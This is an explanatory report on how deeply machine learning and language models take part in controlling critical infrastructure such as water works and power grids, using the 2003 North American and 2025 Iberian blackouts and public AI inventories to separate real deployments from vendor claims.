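# How Deeply AI Is Integrated in Critical Infrastructure Control Today

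## How infrastructure is controlled and how far AI can take part

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long: electricity grids, pipelines, water works, air traffic control, telecom networks, payments, road signals and railways. Automatic equipment has run much of it for decades, while people supervise from control rooms. Engineers call the programmable part of this equipment operational technology (OT), meaning computers that measure or change something in the physical world, unlike office computers. Machine learning and, more recently, large language models have begun to appear in and around these systems, in very different roles. The phrase "AI in critical infrastructure" can refer to a model that produces a maintenance forecast for an engineer to read next week or to one that changes the speed of a motor this second.

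### One loop, from sensor to pump

A small town might pump treated water up to a tank on a hill. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. A controller compares that level with a target, called the set-point, and starts the pump when the level is too low. The level rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. This cycle of measuring, comparing and adjusting is called a control loop. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same parts: sensors, controllers and actuators. Actuators are the devices that move the process, such as control valves, breakers and motors.

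The controller usually sits in a cabinet near the equipment. Often it is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs a short program over and over. The program for the town's pump could be two lines long, one to start the pump when the water level in the tank drops below 3.5 metres and one to stop it when the level reaches 4.5 metres. The program doesn't depend on the control room, so the tank keeps filling even when the connection between them fails.

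The control room connects to the field sites through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A central server polls the sites for readings (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example intervals), stores them, shows them on the operator's screen, and can send back new set-points. The operator watches the levels, handles alarms, raises the target before a hot weekend, and takes over by hand when something breaks, but normally leaves the program in the cabinet to switch the pump on and off. Control therefore runs in two nested loops, a slow outer one that sets the target and a fast inner one that works to meet it. A learned model can be added to the outer loop without changing the program in the cabinet.

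Power grids use the same arrangement with different hardware. An operator can open a breaker at a distant substation through SCADA, but a protective relay beside the breaker will also open it when a fault occurs, using local programming and no instructions from the control centre. Operators also have software to help them interpret what they see. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists several tools, including a state estimator, which calculates load and generation across the network and fills in for failed meters, and contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if a given piece of equipment failed. Payments and telecom have fewer valves and motors but follow the same pattern. A card network, for example, receives a transaction, checks it against limits, and approves or declines it.

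NIST uses "closed loop" for any loop whose output feeds back into its input, so the town's two-line pump program qualifies. Because the issue with AI is whether a person approves each action, this report uses the term for a loop in which software's decision takes effect without that approval.

### Layers by speed

Whether a person can approve an action depends first on how fast the action has to happen. The grid is the clearest example because supply has to match demand at every moment. NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares a generator to a pump that feeds an open tank, where the water's depth represents the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second in North America. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the frequency falls and several layers of control respond in turn.

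| Layer | Typical speed | On the grid | At the water works | Can a person check the action first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | A relay trips a breaker on a fault | A breaker cuts power to a short-circuited pump motor | No; engineers check the settings beforehand |
| Regulation | Seconds to a few minutes | Governors and a central computer adjust generators | A controller holds pressure steady | Not each action; an operator watches and can take over |
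| Dispatch | Minutes | Operators and software choose which plants produce how much | An operator chooses which pumps run | Often, if the procedure leaves a step for it |
| Planning | Hours or days | Staff schedule plants and maintenance for the coming days | Staff draw up tomorrow's pumping schedule | Yes |

In practice, the line between regulation and dispatch is not sharp. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) distinguishes the two stages of grid regulation by location. Primary control happens at the device, chiefly through governors, which raise a generator's output when frequency falls. Secondary control comes from a central system, through manual or automated dispatch. EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System* gives response times of 15 to 30 seconds for primary control and 200 seconds for secondary, both automatic, and 15 minutes for a tertiary stage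 that starts only at the grid operator's request. The tertiary stage belongs to dispatch, since NERC includes economic dispatch and the re-dispatching of generation in it.

Although the response time is 200 seconds, the control loop repeats every few seconds, too often for a person to vet each correction through a night shift. NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* requires a balancing authority (the organisation that matches supply and demand in one area) to design its system to collect data at least every six seconds for its area control error, the running measure of its imbalance. Dispatchers also make manual adjustments, according to the NERC definition reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025), so people work in this layer without approving each action.

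Physical constraints only partly determine whether software or a person makes a control decision. NIST notes that automatic controllers are used because people may be unable to meet some timing requirements reliably, but that complex systems such as air traffic control need human operators to make sure control actions serve the larger objective. Software approves card payments because shoppers and shops would not tolerate a ten-minute wait, even though the delay would cause no physical damage.

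### Rules, optimisers, learned models and language models

Much of the software in these layers is classical automatic control, which follows rules or equations that engineers wrote and contains nothing learned from data. The two-line pump program is one example. A slightly better version would set the pump's speed in proportion to the shortfall, speed = *K* × (target level − actual level), with an engineer choosing *K*.

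Mathematical optimisation also belongs to the classical family, though its results can look clever. Suppose electricity is cheaper at night. An optimiser can search for the pumping schedule that minimises the bill,

$$\min \sum_t p_t e_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\min} \le L_t \le L_{\max},$$

where $p_t$ is the price of electricity in hour $t$, $e_t$ the energy the pump uses and $L_t$ the tank level. The schedule may surprise the engineer, but she wrote the objective and the limits, and she can check whether a given answer respects them.

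Machine learning (ML) fits a rule to data instead of relying on a person to write it. The optimiser above, for example, needs a forecast of how much water the town will use tomorrow. An engineer could feed years of meter readings and weather records to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions match past demand. The engineer doesn't have to specify how a heatwave changes demand on a public holiday, but also can't simply read that relationship off the finished model. Generative AI is a branch of ML whose models, chiefly large language models (LLMs), produce text, code or plans. If asked for a pumping plan, such a model would write one that looks plausible but may be wrong. When the model can also use tools, for instance to send the plan to the SCADA server, people call it an agent.

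Official definitions of AI are looser than this. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and elsewhere, counts statistical modelling and even ladder logic, the traditional programming style of PLCs, as AI techniques. By that definition, the town's pump already runs on AI. The agencies then limit their advice to ML, LLMs and agents, which is a more useful scope. They typically place predictive ML at the operational levels, from field devices up to site supervision, and LLMs in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Their table includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where each type of AI fits but not what utilities have installed.

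Suppliers of control systems have proposed a stricter boundary. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing built on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. In it, a working group with members from ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other firms proposes a "bright line" between machine learning and generative AI. Machine learning can be deterministic (the same input gives the same output), so engineers can mostly verify it. Generative AI's answers vary from run to run, and the group would bar it from autonomous control wherever a failure would have grave consequences. A person, the "command broker", would have to make the final decision.

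The rule seems sensible, but determinism is a weak reason for it. Much of a language model's variability can be adjusted, since engineers usually build the randomness in. A fixed ML model will repeat the same wrong answer every time it receives weather data unlike anything in its training data. The briefing also describes ML models that keep learning in use, so their responses may change over time. The water works needs a limit on how much harm a wrong output can do, and that limit comes mostly from the safeguards engineers put around the model.

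### Seven degrees of participation

Suppose the town buys a learned model that predicts water demand and works out when the pump should run. The same model can take part in controlling the pump in seven ways.

In *offline analysis*, an engineer runs the model on last year's records on an office computer. She may discover that the pump runs when electricity is expensive and change the schedule next month. The model has no connection to the plant. For this kind of use, CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI system has no persistent connection back into it.

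In *shadow mode*, the model receives live readings and calculates, say every five minutes, how it would run the pump. It logs the results, but neither the operator nor the equipment acts on them, so a trial can run for a year in a real control centre without affecting the water supply. Engineers later compare the log with what happened.

At the *advisory* degree, the AI's output appears on the operator's screen as a recommendation, such as starting a pump at 2 a.m. If the operator agrees, she enters the command herself. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes ML decision support of this kind, which can give operators real-time insights and recommendations. The word "can" leaves it unclear how much of this support is already used in the control room.

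With *human-approved action*, the software prepares the start command and executes it once the operator confirms. Formally, this hardly differs from advice, but the operator can agree with one click, whereas following advice takes more work.

*Automatic input* is the degree that people most easily miss. The model forecasts tomorrow's demand, the optimiser uses that forecast to write the schedule, and the PLC follows it. No one reviews each forecast. The pump's timing therefore depends on the AI's predictions, even though the vendor can truthfully say that its AI never commands the pump. If the forecast is half the real demand, even an optimiser that is working correctly will let the tank run low. In this town, the old rule in the cabinet would still start the pump at 3.5 metres, provided the engineers kept it.

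In a *bounded closed loop*, the model sets the pump's speed, perhaps every minute, without an operator's approval. Engineers let it choose only speeds between 60 and 90 per cent of the maximum, and only while the level is between 3.5 and 4.5 metres. If the level leaves that range, the PLC's old program takes over. CISA asks for this sort of failsafe, which returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. It also notes that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads.

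An *unrestricted closed loop* has no band and no fallback. The model can keep pumping into an overflowing tank or leave the pump off while the tank empties, and no independent controller steps in. Pure cases are hard to construct even in theory, because a motor normally keeps its electrical protection no matter what sets its speed. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

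The same product can have different degrees of AI involvement, depending on how it is used. A demand forecast is advisory when it appears on an operator's screen and an automatic input when it feeds an optimiser, and one utility may use it both ways. The degree does not indicate how strong the evidence for a deployment is, since a vendor can announce a closed loop that no one has installed.

### Why the degree matters for cascades

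A cascade is a failure that causes further failures, often in other systems. In a NIST example that involves no AI, a microwave link carrying SCADA traffic for a transmission grid fails. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes a blackout across a wide area. The blackout can then affect refineries, water treatment and the pipelines that need electricity to move fuel.

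Arguments that AI could start or worsen such a chain usually involve a wrong output whose effects spread faster than people can respond. That requires the output to take effect before anyone can check it. An error in offline analysis or shadow mode does not affect operations by itself. Bad advice can do damage, and could do it in many places if many control rooms buy the same model, but only after operators read it and act on it, and each of them may notice that it makes no sense. With automatic inputs and closed loops, the output takes effect without that check. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it lists a higher risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects of unreliable AI.

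Acting unchecked is necessary for this kind of spread, but it isn't sufficient, because the physical system may be slow. People can still stop an error after it has taken effect if

$$t_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}.$$

An operator may have an hour to correct a model's error or no time at all, even when the model's degree of participation is the same. Suppose the town's tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and the pump adds 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, so the level rises half a metre an hour. If a faulty model keeps the pump running past 4.5 metres and the tank overflows at 5, the operator has an hour to step in, and a SCADA system that polls every minute will raise the alarm almost at once. But if the model stops the pump abruptly at full flow, a pressure wave runs down the pipe at hundreds of metres a second and may burst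 it before the operator can react.

Requiring an operator to confirm commands does not guarantee that the operator checks them. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that a major grid disturbance can generate hundreds or even thousands of alarms. An operator who has to approve commands during such a disturbance may approve them unread, so a human-approved loop can come close to a closed loop in an emergency.

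Limits around a model also leave a gap, because engineers usually set them one site at a time. If a thousand water works ran the same bounded model, a shared price signal could lead them all to start their pumps in the same minute. Every pump would stay within its permitted band and every tank would be fine, but no site's limits would cover the effect on the grid of a thousand motors starting together.

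## Automatic control that is not machine learning

Power grids ran largely in closed loop long before anyone proposed using neural networks to control them. Protective relays disconnect equipment when they detect abnormal conditions, under-frequency load shedding cuts off customers when generation falls short, and automatic generation control (AGC) corrects small everyday imbalances. All three act without a person's approval, and all three can work from rules and arithmetic written by engineers. They played very different roles in two of the worst blackouts of the past quarter century, which makes those blackouts a good test of arguments about AI and cascading failure.

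### Relays and load shedding

When a transmission line touches a tree, its current surges and its voltage drops. The most common device for detecting this is the impedance relay, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The relay divides voltage by current,

$$Z = \frac{V}{I},$$

and opens the line's circuit breakers if the result stays below a chosen value for a chosen time. Each relay covers three zones. Zone 1 is the nearest 80 per cent of the line, where the relay trips with no delay. Zone 2 extends slightly past the far end, with a short delay. Zone 3 extends well beyond the line and acts more slowly, as a backup in case equipment further along fails to clear a fault.

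A low ratio usually means a fault, but it can also mean that a healthy line is carrying too much current. Suppose the voltage sags to 80 per cent of normal and the current doubles because neighbouring lines have gone out of service. The ratio falls to 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40 per cent of its normal value. If engineers set the threshold at 45 per cent, the relay will disconnect the healthy line, and its current will move to the remaining lines.

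Under-frequency load shedding needs only one measurement, the grid's frequency. If a piece of the grid breaks away with 10,000 MW of demand and 7,500 MW of generation, it has to shed a quarter of its demand quickly. Otherwise the frequency keeps falling until the generators' own protection disconnects them and everyone in that piece loses power. In 2003, the schemes in New York and New England were set to disconnect the first customers at 59.3 Hz and more at each lower step. The last step was just above 57.5 Hz, the setting for generator protection. NERC required schemes that could shed at least 25 to 30 per cent of a region's load. The Northeast had adopted its criteria after a blackout in 1965, so software and relays have been used to cut power to whole districts there for decades.

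### The arithmetic of automatic generation control

AGC works all day, in much gentler conditions. Its starting point is the area control error (ACE), which NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) defines as

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}.$$

$NI_A$ is the actual net interchange, meaning the power that flows out to neighbouring areas minus the power that flows in, and $NI_S$ is the scheduled figure. $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $I_{ME}$ corrects for meter error and is normally close to zero. The frequency bias $B$ says how much the area should change its output when frequency moves, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. It is negative because output should rise when frequency falls, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. (Western North America adds one more term, to correct clocks that run off the grid's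 frequency.)

Take an area that is sending out 50 MW less than it promised while the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. Its bias is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz and its meters are accurate. Then

$$\text{ACE} = -50 - 10(-100)(-0.02) - 0 = -50 - 20 = -70\ \text{MW}.$$

The area should be generating 70 MW more, 50 MW to meet its scheduled interchange and 20 MW as its share of supporting the grid's frequency. AGC signals the participating generators to raise their output, using pulses on some systems and new set-points on others. The cycle then repeats.

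The frequency term also helps determine which area should correct an imbalance. Suppose a power plant fails in a neighbouring area and the frequency drops by the same 0.02 Hz. Governors in the first area add 20 MW of output, which flows to the neighbour and raises interchange to 20 MW above schedule. ACE is then 20 − 20 = 0, so AGC keeps the extra output. Only the area that lost the plant has a large negative ACE. Without the frequency term, each neighbour's AGC would reverse the increase its governors had just made. The two terms cancel exactly only when $B$ matches the area's real response, and in practice $B$ is an approximation.

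A list of glossary terms from NERC (2023) defines automatic generation control (AGC) by its purpose, which is to keep area control error within the limits set by reliability standards. A company could therefore use a machine-learning controller and still call the system AGC, but AGC doesn't require one.

### What automation did in August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Shortly after 14:14, almost two hours before the cascading failure, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an alarm. When its server failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. For over an hour no one in the control room realised the program had failed. Lines were tripping after contact with trees, and staff at neighbouring organisations phoned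 to report the trips, but the operators discounted the calls because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

The alarm program was advisory software and controlled no equipment. Its failure mattered because the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. FirstEnergy also lost AGC, which is closed-loop control, during two short periods that afternoon when both servers were down, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no apparent effect on the blackout. A simple ranking of risk by degree of automation would put AGC above the alarm program, so it fits this case poorly.

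The cascade began at 16:05:57, when the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped. The Task Force gives three reasons why the failure spread beyond Ohio. First, several other lines had already failed and voltages were weak, so losing Sammis-Star overloaded many of the remaining lines. Second, many of the key lines that tripped over the next five minutes had zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with similar settings, that responded to overloads as if they were faults. Third, the companies involved had not coordinated their settings for lines, generators and load shedding to limit a cascade. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

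Load shedding disconnected roughly 25,000 MW across the affected regions, with mixed results. Ontario's relays dropped about 12 per cent of its remaining load and, seconds later, another 19 per cent. The frequency still fell to 56 Hz and the province lost 22,500 MW of load, partly because many generators were set to disconnect too early, so supply kept shrinking as the relays cut demand. In western New York, supply exceeded demand. Load shedding there, together with 2,300 MW of Ontario hydro power left on the New York side of the break, pushed the frequency up to 63.4 Hz, and five nuclear units tripped.

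Automation also helped stop the blackout from spreading. Relays on long lines between Pennsylvania and New York opened early and automatically, which helped separate the failing region from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England kept power as an electrical island. The investigators also thought the whole blackout might have been prevented if an automatic under-voltage scheme had shed 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped, but no such scheme existed there.

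None of the causes the Task Force gives for the blackout's spread involves a learned model. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects even "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and holds responsible the people and organisations that had let the defects stand. That is a fair judgement about who should have prevented the blackout, but it doesn't explain why a problem in Ohio reached Ontario and New York within minutes. Any explanation of that has to include the relay settings.

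### What automation did in April 2025

Excessive voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and the final sequence of events was very short. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E Expert Panel, 2026) describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
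| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Operators use it to raise or lower voltage. Many generators were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. When the voltage got too high for a generator, its protection system disconnected it to protect the plant. That generator then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next generator disconnected. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the applicable requirements or didn't suit the needs of the wider system.

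Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was overvoltage. It may even have raised the voltage further. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, and the panel notes elsewhere that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

Some of the protection was missing because it depended on manual action. Shunt reactors absorb reactive power, and Spanish operators switch them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier in the day, when oscillations on the grid lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was connected, and manual switching was too slow to bring in the rest. Many wind and solar plants could not help either, because they ran in a mode that tied their reactive power to their output, regardless of the voltage. Only 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and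 the separation from France, so a procedure that relied on an operator's confirmation had very little chance of working.

Spain and Portugal lost all of their load in the blackout of 28 April 2025, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the public argument was about renewable energy and Spain's planned exit from nuclear power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the grid operators' official summary, attributes the event to many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generator disconnections. Neither the summary nor the panel's presentation of the root causes lists a learned model among the factors. ML may still have been in use that day. For example, a learned forecast could have influenced the morning's schedules without anyone having reason to list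 it as a cause.

### Where the European Union draws the line

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats inference as indispensable and excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That exclusion would cover a relay that trips a line by such rules, though a lawyer could mistake it for AI because it takes in data and makes a decision that affects the physical world.

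The guidelines don't mention relays or AGC, but the exclusion fits them well. An engineer chooses the threshold for $Z$, the frequency for each step of load shedding, and the value of $B$. The software then compares, multiplies and subtracts. Conventional railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, also works from fixed rules. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead using a fixed scoring formula, and very simple predictors, such as one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

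Optimisation is harder to classify. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods", alongside expert systems, among the techniques that can make something an AI system. But they exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, even when those systems contain machine learning. One excluded example is a satellite network in which learned models predict traffic and help to allocate power and bandwidth. The guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system falls outside the definition. Yet their examples of AI systems include a model that predicts energy consumption from smart meters, weather and customer behaviour.

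Lawyers could therefore argue at length about whether economic dispatch, the optimisation that decides how much each power plant produces, is an "AI system" under the Act, although its classical form probably isn't. In practice, it matters more that the legal and technical categories don't coincide. A utility might truthfully say that it operates no "AI system" under the Act while a learned approximation runs inside its optimiser, so anyone counting ML in control rooms has to ask which methods are used rather than rely on the legal label.

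The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, and the formal text is dated 29 July 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), also from February, criticised them as unclear. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), an April note from the law firm Orrick, called them a useful tool for companies. The criticism has some force for optimisation, but a plain threshold relay is about as clearly outside the definition as a system can be. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

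### What a learned model would change

The August 2003 blackout is evidence about fast automatic devices on a tightly connected network. Those devices made wrong decisions that nobody approved, and the damage spread faster than people could react. CISA and its partner agencies define AI so broadly that the definition covers even ladder logic. Applied literally, it would make the blackout an AI disaster, though the agencies don't claim this. Even under that definition, the blackout would not be evidence about learned models, because the behavior of zone 3 relays can't show how often a neural network makes mistakes.

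Control systems can be fast and tightly coupled without machine learning. A protective relay can trip in less than a tenth of a second using one division. When a line goes out of service, physics shifts its power to other lines, whatever software opened the breaker. The Task Force describes a cascade as something that people cannot stop once it has started, and it was writing about equipment with fixed settings. So a utility with no AI in its control loops may still be at risk of a fast failure that people cannot stop. Telecom networks carry a similar risk, since a wrong configuration can cause a large outage. Putting a person back in the loop is not always the remedy, as the hand-switched reactors in Spain showed.

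Written rules can fail in situations that engineers didn't anticipate, just as machine learning can fail in conditions absent from its training data, a risk its critics rightly raise. An overload produced readings that matched the zone 3 relays' settings for a fault. The Iberian defence plans dealt with low frequency, but the danger was high voltage. A model trained on past European blackouts would have had no example of an overvoltage cascade either, since there hadn't been one.

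The difference lies in how engineers can find such an error beforehand. For an impedance relay, they can plot every combination of voltage and current that will cause a trip and check whether an overload falls inside that area. This check could have revealed the 2003 problem. Engineers can't make such a plot for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They can test the network on many cases and limit its output, but they may not know which untested combination of inputs will produce a bad command. It is also harder to work out after an accident why the network acted as it did. Classical equipment can be hard to investigate too. In 2003, investigators had no useful information about why 40 per cent of the generators that went off-line had tripped. But this was usually because a record was missing, which better recorders could fix. Even a complete record of a neural network's inputs and outputs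 can leave investigators without an explanation.

If many operators used the same model, its errors could be more alike from one operator to the next. Shared weaknesses are not new, since relays of one basic design caused trouble across several companies' lines in 2003. But those companies had chosen their settings separately, and the lines differed in length and voltage, which is partly why some tripped while others held. A shared model would remove that variety, and one faulty update from its vendor could reach every control room at once. Variety alone does not stop failures from spreading, though. The Task Force listed uncoordinated settings among the reasons the blackout spread, and the same variety led some generators to trip before load shedding could help them.

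## How to tell deployed AI from vendor claims

Much of the public information about machine learning in control rooms comes from the companies that sell the software. A supplier can write "AI now optimises the network" about software that a utility has relied on for ten years or about a trial that ended after a month. Operators and governments have less reason to exaggerate, but they make mistakes, so their statements also need checking.

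### Four grades, six questions

A deployment claim has one of four evidence grades. It is *independently confirmed* if someone with no stake in the result, such as an accident investigator or an outside researcher, has checked the system or its records. It is *operator-reported* if the organisation that runs the infrastructure describes its own use and nobody else has checked. It is *vendor-reported* if the information comes only from the seller. It is *only announced* if there is a contract, plan or launch event, but nobody yet claims that the system is doing the job.

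Each grade applies to a single claim. If an inspector visits the town's water works and finds a learned model setting the pump's speed, the model's presence is independently confirmed, but the 10 per cent saving claimed in the supplier's brochure is still vendor-reported.

A reader can judge what a vendor's claim amounts to by asking which function the model performs, whether it can write to the control system or only read from it, what limits apply, what share of the operating time it runs, who measured the result, and what takes over when it fails. For example, a reader could ask these questions if the supplier of a town's pump model announced "the country's first autonomous water plant".

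The model's function may be small, such as setting the speed of one pump while the filters and chlorine dosing run on the same programs as before. Its access is harder to establish. A model described by its supplier as having read-only access to SCADA can still be an automatic input, even though the description suggests that it only displays advice on a screen. This happens if, for example, the model saves its forecast to a file that an optimiser reads every night. It helps to ask where the output goes next and whether a person looks at it before it gets there.

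Then there is operating time. Say the engineers keep the model's earlier speed limits and let it run only on weekdays from nine to five, when someone can watch it. That is 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24 per cent. If the model cuts the cost of pumping by 10 per cent in those hours, and pumping costs about the same at all hours, the weekly bill falls by

$$0.24 \times 10\% = 2.4\%.$$

A supplier can truthfully report a 10 percent reduction, but the figure may come from comparing this July with last July, when people watered their lawns more because of a drought. A better test would switch the model on and off in alternate weeks and have an independent party read the meter. If the model stops, the old two-line program in the control cabinet takes over.

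At the "first autonomous water plant", AI controls one pump in a closed loop, within set limits, for about a quarter of the week. That should still count as real closed-loop control, but the words "first" and "autonomous" add very little because the supplier chose the definition. A telecom company's claim to "Level 4" on the autonomy scale of TM Forum, an industry association, raises the same questions about what the AI controls, within what limits, and for how much of the time.

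### Which sources to believe first

| Source, strongest first | Reason for the rank | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports and regulatory filings | Investigators can examine records, and companies answer to a regulator | Systems that have not failed; places with no duty to file |
| Government inventories of AI use | Agencies have to report, including on minor uses | Private and municipal utilities |
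| Peer-reviewed field trials | Researchers set out their method and the model's limits | Whether the operator kept the system afterwards |
| Operators' own papers | The writers know the equipment | Results the operator prefers not to publish |
| Surveys | They cover many organisations | Who chose to answer, and what they understood |
| Press releases | They give a product and a date | Most of the six questions |

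The sources are ordered by how hard it is for a false statement in them to go uncorrected, not by how much information they provide. An inventory may establish that an agency uses a model, but a good field trial gives far better evidence of what the model controlled and for how long.

Regulators can also create evidence by requiring disclosure. New York's utility regulator has ordered utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and the policies that govern them, Utility Dive reports. The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. As with the EU's definition, it isn't clear whether a classical optimiser counts.

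Operators' own papers are often more modest than suppliers' brochures. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the grid operator PJM sees enormous potential in AI but expects realising it to take time, and describes five needs it must meet first. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) records a meeting of six grid operators, from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas, most of which were still exploring the techniques. In the Electric Power Research Institute presentation *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, Tuohy (2025) found "good ideas but generally low level of maturity and adoption".

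Such papers still need careful reading. ERCOT lists ML applications at grid operators in general, "such as those in ERCOT", so an application on its list may not be in use in Texas.

### The US federal inventories

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 list contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which calculates a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop (2026) puts the growth at nearly 70 per cent, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024, so the two outlets probably started from different versions of the earlier list. NASA's total jumped after it changed how it reported, so some of the growth doesn't reflect greater use of AI.

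The total also combines uses at four different stages, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the rules from the White House budget office, has agencies list them all. "Pre-deployment" covers anything in development or acquisition, and a "pilot" is a limited test. "Retired" uses, about 9 per cent of the 2025 list, stay on it for a year after the agency drops them. A use counts as "deployed" when the agency is actively authorising or using it, so an entry at this stage could describe a tool that staff have permission to use but seldom open.

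The inventory has no field for whether the AI can act without a person's approval. Agencies describe the system's outputs in their own words, which may or may not make this clear. They must report whether there is a suitable fail-safe only for deployed uses that they themselves have classified as high-impact.

For electric power, the most relevant agency is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that runs dams and nuclear plants. TVA has identified no high-impact use of AI, which it defines as one that directly affects individual rights or public safety. This is mild evidence that no learned model controls a TVA dam or reactor by itself, since a failure there would affect the public. But TVA made this classification itself, and the classification also exempts it from answering the fail-safe question for anything on its list.

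In an article on the Department of Energy's inventory, which has 340 entries, FedScoop (2026) wrote that the department "began offloading some emergency operations to AI". The department lists the system as deployed since January 2025. Software from the company Dataminr processes text to provide information about incidents around nuclear security sites and other department locations. That sounds advisory, and it has nothing to do with controlling the grid. The department describes the AI as working "in place of a large team that would be required", which doesn't show that an existing team lost its work. The deployment is operator-reported and probably real, but "offloading emergency operations" overstates what the software does.

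The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water, but local utilities run most of the pumps, and they don't report to the federal AI inventory. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) covers AI in the agency's own workforce and mission. Even a complete and accurate EPA list would therefore reveal very little about whether utilities use learned models to control their pumps.

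A government inventory of AI use can be disputed even when the government runs the control system itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for air traffic. The Department of Transportation once listed the FAA's air traffic organisation as using ChatGPT for "code writing assistance", and said the tool had been in production for less than a year. The FAA then denied using ChatGPT in any of its systems, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. If the FAA is right, the inventory recorded a deployment that did not exist. Even if the entry was correct, using ChatGPT to help write code is very different from using it to direct aircraft.

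Agencies have also filled in the inventory form loosely. The Department of Energy's *DOE 2023 AI Use Case Inventory* (2023) lists, under "use case name", a memorandum of understanding with the nuclear regulator to cooperate on data analytics. The entry records an agreement, so it doesn't count as a running system at any evidence grade.

### Vendor pages and the Idaho catalogue

GE Vernova makes power equipment and the software that many grid control rooms use, so it is well placed to know what AI does there. On its web page *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room*, the company calls AI and ML "the way of the future for grids" and lists what utilities "can" achieve with them, including resilience and efficiency. The present-tense title, however, sounds like a report of something that has happened.

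GE Vernova answers none of the six questions there. It names no utility, no function that a model performs and no measured result, and it doesn't distinguish advice from control. The page advertises a paper by the market research firm IDC, which GE Vernova sponsored and offers in exchange for the reader's contact details. The page doesn't reach even the "only announced" grade, because it announces no particular deployment, though the paper may describe real ones and GE Vernova's customers may well run learned models. The title of the company's white paper *AI at the Helm* suggests control, but the abstract discusses near real-time data processing, fewer outages and strategies for digitalisation.

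Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has an outside catalogue of such products that may help. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* covers AI in five kinds of grid software, including SCADA and the energy management systems that transmission control rooms use, and sorts products into four levels. "Traditional" means the laboratory found no evidence of AI, and "emerging" means the vendor is planning or developing it. "Hybrid" products connect to outside AI software, while "native" products have AI as part of their core.

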